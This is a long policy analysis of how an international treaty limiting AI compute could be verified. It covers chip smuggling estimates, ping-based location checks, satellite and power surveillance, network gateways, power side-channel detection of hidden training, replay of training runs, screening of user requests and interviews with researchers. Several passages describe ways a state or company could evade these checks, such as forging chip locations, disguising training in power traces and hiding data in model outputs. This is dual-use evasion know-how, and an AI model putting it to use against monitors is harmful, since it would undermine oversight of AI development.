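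Counting in person can fail too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a press investigation into smugglers who learned of a coming inspection. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. A copied label would not fool an inspector who could identify the chip itself. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes a method that recognises individual chips by measuring their hardware, and that re-identified up to 100 percent of them in small tests. It is unknown whether this would work on millions of chips, some with owners who want to disguise them.

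Inspectors can also compare the customs records of exporting and importing countries. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the two customs services may also classify the same goods differently.

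Some older chips will probably never appear in the records. Nvidia sold its A100 chip worldwide until the United States restricted it in October 2022, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls working out China's share "an imprecise science". The chips Nvidia later sold legally to China are easier to count because it designed them specifically for that market.

An owner who declares smuggled chips risks American sanctions. Drafters should probably offer an amnesty for all chips declared by a set date, regardless of how they arrived. The US government would dislike forgiving violations of its export controls, but without an amnesty Chinese firms would have a strong reason to hide the chips that cannot be traced through American records.

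Scher and colleagues propose that owners move their chips into monitored facilities once inspectors have found them. After the deadline for moving them, an inspector who finds 500 chips in a warehouse no longer has to establish what they are doing, because keeping them there is itself a violation. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial.

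### Following new production

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced AI chips that American firms design. A handful of companies supply the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could register each chip before it is sold, if the host governments agreed.

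Comparing records from different companies would also help expose secret production. A factory that secretly made extra processors would need extra memory, and the memory makers keep their own delivery records. In 2026 there was little spare supply to divert. IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers had far more orders than they could fill, and that some customers were offering double the regular price.

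China's own production weakens this advantage. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but Chinese chipmakers are using older deep ultraviolet machines to make near-frontier chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, lead this effort. The process is inefficient and expensive, and Huawei's output is still a fraction of what the American-led industry makes.

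Foreign companies' records may become less useful for counting China's AI chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. Under strict enforcement of US export controls, the American total in 2030 would be 17 times the Chinese one if China's chip factories expand slowly, but only 5 times if they expand quickly. In the fast case, a large part of China's stock would come from factories whose output no foreign company records.

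American inspectors would therefore need access to those factories, and even then they could miss many chips. A chipmaker cuts many chips from each silicon wafer, and some of them do not work. Suppose a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and reports that 30 percent of the chips work, or 90,000 a month (the numbers in this example are invented). If 35 percent actually work, the factory can hide 15,000 chips a month, or 180,000 a year. Even if each had only half the performance of an H100, they would amount to 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than a year-long frontier training run needs. Counting wafers would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to watch the testing line and collect the rejects.

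Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes supply chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen. China's chip factories are the clearest example, because a treaty signed in 2030 might have to cover many more of them.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026, Tavenner mentions an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The source is most likely Epoch AI, whose median for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria has a median of 452,000, but that counts H100-equivalents, and his figure for chips is 378,000. Many of the smuggled chips are more powerful than an H100, so Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher, about 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6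 million.

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and made an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. It ran both calculations many times, varying the uncertain inputs. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000, and the published figure combines the two.

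The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and the authorities have discovered between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The export-side estimate of diverted chips would be eight times as large at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80 percent.

Almost 90 percent of the alleged 282,000 also comes from two cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and the $2.5 billion of hardware that US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting. If Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's chips, that total shrinks by nearly two-fifths. Epoch AI did allow for the possibility that none of the missing chips had gone to China.

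Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria extended this work to 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on it.

For a treaty, the width of these ranges matters more than the medians. Epoch AI's interval spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 16 times the stock needed for a year-long frontier run. A single project with the median amount could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. But many buyers hold these chips, and a government would have to collect them or link them up to use them together.

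The leakage happened under weaker enforcement than a treaty would presumably have. The US export-control agency is so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has been "almost impossible", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Beijing has had no duty to help, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. A treaty would bring Chinese police into the search. It would also push dealers who now advertise openly and talk to reporters into hiding, so outsiders might learn less than they do today.

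### What location checks can do

Inspectors who have counted a chip need to know whether it moves. In a ping check, trusted servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, which is meant to stop another device from answering in its place.

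The most thorough assessment of methods for locating chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, inventory software and posting chips to an inspector all fell short on security. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them. It recommends a central ping system to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up.

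CSET thinks location checks would help investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the report, told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling they would deter is "unknowable". CSET estimates that the checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An owner could therefore move chips from a declared data centre to a covert one in the next town without changing the result. A ping also does not show who is using the chip.

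A capable adversary could fake a chip's location. Scher and Thiergart explain that if engineers extract a chip's secret key, they can move the chip elsewhere and have another device answer from the permitted place. This might be too difficult for a smuggler, but a treaty has to work against governments with excellent laboratories. Fingerprinting the hardware, as Tee and Happel propose, would make this deception harder.

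*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require cloud providers outside the United States to use its free location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions in use. It relies on signed replies, which Voltgrid News reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes all Huawei chips, as well as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024.

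The existing proposals also rely on Americans to run the system. CSET wants the US Commerce Department to certify the operator. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, that bill before Congress would leave the data with companies, which would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Beijing is unlikely to accept either arrangement as proof of where American chips are. A treaty would need servers that all three governments can inspect, and Chinese chips would have to respond to them too. Even then, a ping system would only flag a registered chip that moves or stops responding, so it could not find a chip that its owner never registered and keeps offline.

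### Looking for the building

If too many chips are missing from the inventory, the parties have to look for places where someone could be using them. They can do part of this without permission, through national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing).

**Satellite images** work best on large sites. A data centre for 100,000 chips usually takes a year or more to build, and analysts could see large halls, rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and a new substation. They could not see which chips were inside, and ordinary cloud data centres look much like AI ones. A government could also put the chips in an old factory, a tunnel or a military base, and a thousand chips would fit in part of a warehouse.

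Heat can help show whether a suspicious building is in use, since nearly all the electricity that chips consume ends up as heat. Infrared sensors have a good chance of detecting 140 megawatts from one site, but a 1.4-megawatt data centre is hard to tell from a small factory. The operator can also hide the heat by releasing it into a river or building next to a steelworks. The best military sensors are secret, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how small a site a government could detect.

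Electricity use provided a clue in the Supermicro case. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That strongly suggests that many of the servers went elsewhere, but investigators had to know about the shipments before they could make the comparison. Inside a country that is cheating, the grid operator may be helping to hide the site. Foreign analysts would then have to look for power lines, generators or fuel deliveries, and they would have little hope of noticing a site that uses 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes.

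Purchasing and construction records can reveal much smaller sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users, including through purchases by universities. Chinese financing filings also suggest that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to Grunewald, the owner of the servers is a company that distributes drones, and the firm that sold them to it is controlled by an online alcohol retailer, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Satellite images would not show such deals. However, these records exist because companies were doing more or less ordinary business. A government running a secret project could classify its contracts and buy transformers and cooling equipment through firms that also supply legal data centres.

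Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect these unilateral methods to reveal the broad shape of a state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power, but to be of limited use for learning what computations the state is running. A party that found a suspicious building would therefore usually request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. A worker at the site might also reveal more than any sensor could.

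### Why count chips if the violation needs a building?

Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on chips and their supply chain. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to detect, that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would control. They also cite distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together.

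In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. In some newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and exchanges updates only occasionally, so slower links between cities are enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a participating site with 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 chips in total, could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days if they lost no efficiency. If coordination wasted a fifth of the work (a figure invented for illustration), they would need about a year. Each site would draw 7 megawatts, compared with 140 for a single site with all the chips.

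Harack and colleagues assume that splitting training across sites will lose very little efficiency, and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, which is prudent for a treaty that may last decades. Even five of the 16-chip clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could together exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. The draft forbids using them together, but an inspector who visited any one of them would find a legal number of chips. A frontier-sized run done this way would take almost 5,000 clusters, which would be very hard to organise in secret.

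Spreading a covert project across many buildings makes each one harder to find, but the project still needs the same number of chips. If it were split among twenty buildings, satellite and power surveys might miss them all, but an accurate chip count would still expose the project. This seems to me the best argument for counting chips, though it depends on a good baseline.

If several hundred thousand chips are already missing when the treaty starts, a covert project can use them and avoid the monitored supply chain.

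Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to track both chips and data centres. Chip records should be the main check on hardware made after the treaty takes effect. Searches for buildings and unexplained power use matter most for older chips that nobody has declared. The danger from these older chips should slowly decline, because chips fail and a covert project could replace them only by getting new ones past the inspectors.

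## Checking what declared data centres are doing

An inspector who finds 10,000 registered chips in the right building still does not know what they are running. Showing inspectors everything would expose a large data centre's weights, code and customer data, which are very valuable to a rival. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the owner cannot fake and that does not reveal these secrets.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify four claims to verify: the declared work happened as declared, it was within the rules, the known chips did nothing else, and there are no hidden chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle support all four claims. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on network links, and sensors for power and other physical signals. The other three rely on people,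 through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expected that a state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers had made much more progress.

Harack and colleagues reached a similar view under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that distributed training is efficient, that algorithms may improve fast, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. To do so, states would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and create a data centre that both sides trust to run private checks.

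### From declaration to report

Suppose a Chinese company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. It says that 9,000 run a chatbot and 1,000 train a weather model that both governments have approved. American inspectors could check this claim in five steps.

1. The company declares which models, code and data it used, on how many chips and for how long. The files themselves stay in its own storage.
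2. It seals the records. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. The inspectors receive the hashes as the work happens, so the company cannot rewrite its records later.
3. The inspectors' own instruments measure network traffic and electricity.
4. The inspectors pick some of the sealed records at random. The company sends the files behind those hashes to a small separate data centre that both sides have secured, where computers repeat the work and test whether the rules allowed it.
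5. The inspectors report to Washington. The report might say only that they checked 300 records, that all 300 matched their hashes and that none was forbidden. The company's own guards make sure that nothing else leaves the building.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is forbidden and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance that they miss every forbidden one is

(1 − p)^k.

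If 1 percent of logged jobs are forbidden and inspectors check 300 jobs at random, the probability that they miss every forbidden job is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Checking 300 jobs works about as well on ten billion records as on ten thousand. Rarer violations require more checks. If only 0.1 percent of the jobs were forbidden, 300 checks would miss them all 74 percent of the time. Inspectors would need 3,200 checks to have a 96 percent chance of finding one, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

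In practice the odds would be somewhat worse, because inspectors can fail to recognise a forbidden job when they check it. If they recognise only 80 percent of the forbidden jobs they check, the 5 percent chance of missing everything rises to 9 percent. A huge training run might also be a single entry among 100,000 chatbot sessions, in which case 300 checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore divide the log into equal slices of chip time, so that a run that used 1 percent of the chip time fills 1 percent of the slices.

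These checks work only if the log is complete. If the company never logs a forbidden job, inspectors can check every record and find nothing wrong. Most of the equipment researchers have proposed is meant to show that no jobs are missing from the log.

### Security features inside the chip

The most direct way to get a complete log would be to have the chips record it. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could record every job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. The signed records would show which code and data produced a model, and they would cover every job as long as the owner could not switch the logging off. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's contribution. Inspectors could use it to test a secret model with secret questions.

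The owner, which may be a state, could try to extract the key, tamper with the chip or disguise one job as another. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind made by itself and its competitor AMD. A manufacturer could also build in a weakness on purpose, so American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

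The features cost little where they already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them with Anthropic to pilot confidential safety tests. But engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at the price Baker and colleagues use. Inspectors should probably treat chip certificates only as supporting evidence until skilled attackers have tried for some years to forge them and failed.

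Engineers could design chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence. This would disable hidden chips too. It would also let one government switch off another country's AI, unless several parties had to agree before anyone withheld a licence.

### Taps on the network

Inspectors can monitor the cables instead of trusting the chips. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world, hashes all the data passing through, and sends the hashes to the inspectors. The results of undeclared work therefore cannot leave through the cables in bulk without appearing in the sealed record of hashes, but the gateway does not reveal what the chips did.

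The design works without a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibre, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it. Some fields in network packets have to be random, and a company could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate the random numbers jointly, each committing to its own number before seeing the other's. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

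The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, and repeating the calculation can give slightly different results, so a company could steer some of the choices and still pass a replay. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

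which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is the worst case, with every chip busy and the company controlling all the answers. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. This is already possible if the hardware and settings stay the same, and DeepSeek has released software that does it for a large commercial model.

A ban on research is harder to enforce than a ban on exporting models, because describing an idea takes much less data than copying a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a company could send about 1,000 bits a day just by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, so the company could send a one-page description of a better training algorithm in less than a month. Its staff could also memorise the algorithm. A gateway can make it hard to steal or move a forbidden model, but inspectors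 still need evidence about what happens inside the data centre.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, far less than the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries. Other teams have built hardware that does similar filtering at that higher speed. The inspectors would also have to make sure that data could not leave the building another way, such as by radio or over the power lines.

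Taps between the chips would reveal much more about the calculations. The strongest version of these taps would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that engineers could add next to an existing chip. It would sit in an enclosure that detects tampering, save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. In late 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in less than two years.

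They also favour a blunter method, limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough to carry the text of answers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. Nobody would have to read the owner's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. But the limit becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train with less communication, and a small group of chips could still do a small training run by itself.

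### What electricity gives away

Chips must draw current to compute, and inspectors can measure that current with instruments the owner does not control. In 2026 several teams tested how much inspectors could learn from such measurements.

The cheapest approach uses sensors that the chips already have. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then tested it against 20 families of methods for disguising training. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest ones, which were new to the software. The method also works only if the owner cannot tamper with the readings. Without special protection in the hardware, an owner could replay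 yesterday's readings while the chips do something else.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Training is easiest to recognise from the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

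In the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, the chip trained only a small set of weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The software detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after they added a rule for spotting the dip. Their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Both teams taught their software to recognise training. If a treaty requires owners to declare all their work, the software only has to check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach, also on one H200. The software was given recordings of permitted work only: reading prompts, generating text and idling. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median of 3 seconds, and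 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the owner's chips have to produce them. In one trial, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed the best-hidden training run. It still recognised openly run training and raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely and later test the monitor with training hidden about as well as a cheat would hide it. The experiment also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, while a real data centre would have to record every kind of work it does.

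**One meter for the whole building** would be much cheaper than a probe on each of several million chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and that needs only two meter readings a second. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without training.

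The best disguise tested varies the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, a heavy burden for a project already short of chips. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, and the software would also flag other work with a regular cycle.

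None of these tests shows how much hidden work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) address that in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The total energy in a period is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy that each kind takes, and E₀ the energy for everything else. A meter measures only E. On an A100 chip, one operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A company could do its declared work with cheap numbers and pretend that they were expensive. It would save up to 1.09 picojoules on each declared operation, and the cheapest hidden operations cost only 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore provide cover for about two hidden ones, as long as the chip has time to do them.

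Inspectors who have a meter and know the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is an upper limit that a real schedule might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity. The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors repeat the declared work to measure the resources it actually uses. To do this, they need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of measuring it is ready for use. Under further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles real AI work, the limit falls to 0.059.

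Nobody has measured these limits for a whole data centre. As a rough illustration, suppose they held for 100,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Hidden work at 0.41 of top speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of a frontier run, in nine months. At 0.059, that would take more than five years, but the hidden work would still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Energy accounting could therefore become a good defence against a hidden frontier run, but it will probably never be enough to enforce the treaty's limit in a large data centre.

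### Replaying a training run

Inspectors must also check whether the declared records are true. Developers save a copy of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector can pick two consecutive copies, load the earlier one in the trusted data centre, run the declared code on the declared data and see whether the result matches the later one. If a run had 10,000 intervals, for example, repeating 300 of them would use 3 percent of the original compute. Researchers call this method proof of learning. It supports the claim that a particular model came from a particular run, but doesn't show whether the developer carried out other runs.

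A company could invent a legitimate-looking training history for a forbidden model. For instance, it could join together parts of different runs. A replay would fail only at the few joins, and a random sample would rarely include one. The company could also submit "training" code that just copies the finished weights from a data file.

Baker and colleagues list many defences. Inspectors can test every interval for sudden jumps in the weights, which takes little compute. They can require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, so that the company cannot choose either to produce the model it wants. They can also check that each saved copy of the model performs best on the data it was trained on most recently, as models normally do. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and someone may think of a new attack.

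Exaggerated declarations may be harder to catch. If the company declares that a job needed 1,000 chips for a week when it needed 800, it gains the use of 200 chips that week and its accounts still balance. Inspectors would have to search the code for useless calculations, which Baker and colleagues consider one of the more difficult checks.

The trusted data centre is the main expense. Inspectors would supply and secure the computers, and the company would control the exits, search people as they leave and block radio signals. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Until it exists, governments could rely more on physical access, for example by letting inspectors read code on the company's premises. That would be quicker to arrange, but the inspectors would see more.

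### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these methods rely on distinguishing training from inference, and reinforcement learning has made that harder. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and its weights are updated afterwards. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the compute.

The company with 9,000 chatbot chips could give the chatbot millions of mathematics problems overnight, when it has few customers, and keep the correct answers. A chip's power use looks much the same whether it is solving problems for later training or for a student. The company could run the updates later on far fewer chips, or at another site, so Gargiulo and Kulp's best clue, the dip during an update, would never appear on the 9,000 chips. Neither their training recordings nor Kimpson's included reinforcement learning, so the published detection rates may not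 apply to it.

Replay also becomes harder when a model produces its training data as it learns. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot put such data in random order. Inspectors therefore lose one of the best defences against invented training histories.

Inspectors could respond by tracing the data. In any approved training run, the developer would have to show where the examples came from, including the program that generated them, and count the compute used to generate them towards the FLOP limit. Sealed network records could show whether large numbers of answers went to the company's own storage instead of to customers. Limits on incoming traffic would also help, because chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning need updated weights as training proceeds. A one-terabyte model would take more than two hours to send over a link of one gigabit a second. A company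 might send only the changes to the weights, so the limit would slow reinforcement learning but not stop it.

### Reading what people ask the models

A permitted model could be used for forbidden research even when hashes match and power readings are normal. To enforce a ban on AI-assisted research, someone has to look at what users ask and what the model answers. Scher and Thiergart write that monitoring inference is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors need to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights under strong security inside a few closely monitored data centres.

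No one could read all the requests, so software would have to screen them, and if forbidden requests are rare, most of those it flags will be innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a billion requests a day and 10,000 of them are for forbidden research. If the software catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will produce 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones, so more than 99 percent of the flagged requests will be innocent. Many of the false flags would fall on programmers, since code that speeds up a weather model can look very similar to code that speeds up AI training.

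Flags are much more likely to be correct if inspectors ignore short conversations and look only at jobs that keep a model working for hours. If there are a million of those a day, 5,000 of them are forbidden and the software is equally accurate, it would flag 4,500 jobs correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. This would also leave most people's private conversations alone. However, a patient cheat could avoid detection by splitting a research project into thousands of short requests.

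The remaining jobs would include legal advice, medical records, company plans and government work. If the software ran inside the trusted data centre and released only its verdicts, foreign inspectors would not have to read any of this. But the inspectors would choose what to test for, and they could use a secret test to look for a political opponent or a trade secret as easily as for AI research. Baker and colleagues suggest using an agreed program to limit what the tests can do. The company could also see the tests in advance, but it could then practise passing them.

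People would eventually have to examine the flagged jobs, because software cannot settle a dispute between governments about whether a job was AI research. A panel from both countries could review the jobs with users' names removed, and the country hosting the data centre could withhold a limited number of files. Users would also need protection from their own government, which could use the same software to search for other things.

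## Checking research and the people who do it

Someone with a new idea for training AI models can usually try it on a small model first, using so few chips that inspectors are unlikely to find them. Chip counts and power meters do little to detect this kind of work. Governments would have to learn about it mostly from what people report, say in interviews and write down.

### How few chips a discovery needs

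In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute such discoveries have taken. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the Scher draft. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original research paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

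About half of the innovations needed less hardware than 8 H100s, so the draft's limit of 16 would not have prevented them. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8, but by Barnett's figures even that would have blocked only about half of the innovations.

The experiments also took few operations. Half of the innovations needed fewer than training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which took about 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that many in under two days at the speed assumed in the chip-counting examples. For 24 of the 36 innovations, all the experiments in the paper together took less than 10²² FLOP, and the draft doesn't require even a single run of that size to be reported. The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

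Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, and he left out later stages of training and everything companies keep secret. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, so the innovations took more compute than the figures show. On the other hand, these researchers had little reason to save compute, and people working under a ban would. The hardware behind new innovations has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A chip limit would then slow research more than it would have in the past.

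### Do small experiments show enough?

An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most valuable ideas of the past decade also depended on scale. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient, and others described in the literature added a further factor of less than 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

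Most of the remaining gain came from a better balance between model size and training data, and from the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM. Both changes help more as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The models in these experiments were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations.

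This finding is good news for a ban. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues rely on comes from a period when developers were using much more compute every year. With compute capped, algorithms might improve more slowly, and the limit on training would last longer. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. If so, under a cap they would look for methods suited to small machines, as Barnett also expects.

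The transformer took very little compute to discover, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained large models with it. A secret team could find the next such idea on a few chips but would probably need many more to confirm and use it. That gives inspectors a second chance to catch the team, though it is uncertain how good that chance is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

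### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, has since catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers violations by a secret state project, a known laboratory, and scattered researchers with few resources. For now, all three need people with rare skills.

Scher estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to monitor.

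A modest staff could interview the smaller groups. Suppose inspectors interview 20,000 people once a year, and each inspector conducts four interviews a week for 45 weeks (both invented figures). That would take about 110 inspectors. Interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would take about 390.

A criminal ban would reduce research even before inspections began. Scher expects most people and companies to obey it, and investors to withdraw from the field. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Chan and colleagues think that cutting the number of researchers to a tenth of today's would probably slow progress dramatically. But Scher's guess cannot apply to scientists whose own government orders them to break the ban, since they would have no reason to fear prosecution at home.

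### A secret state project

A government can pick loyal staff for a secret project, hide them at a military site and lie about what they do. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the best ways to find such a project.

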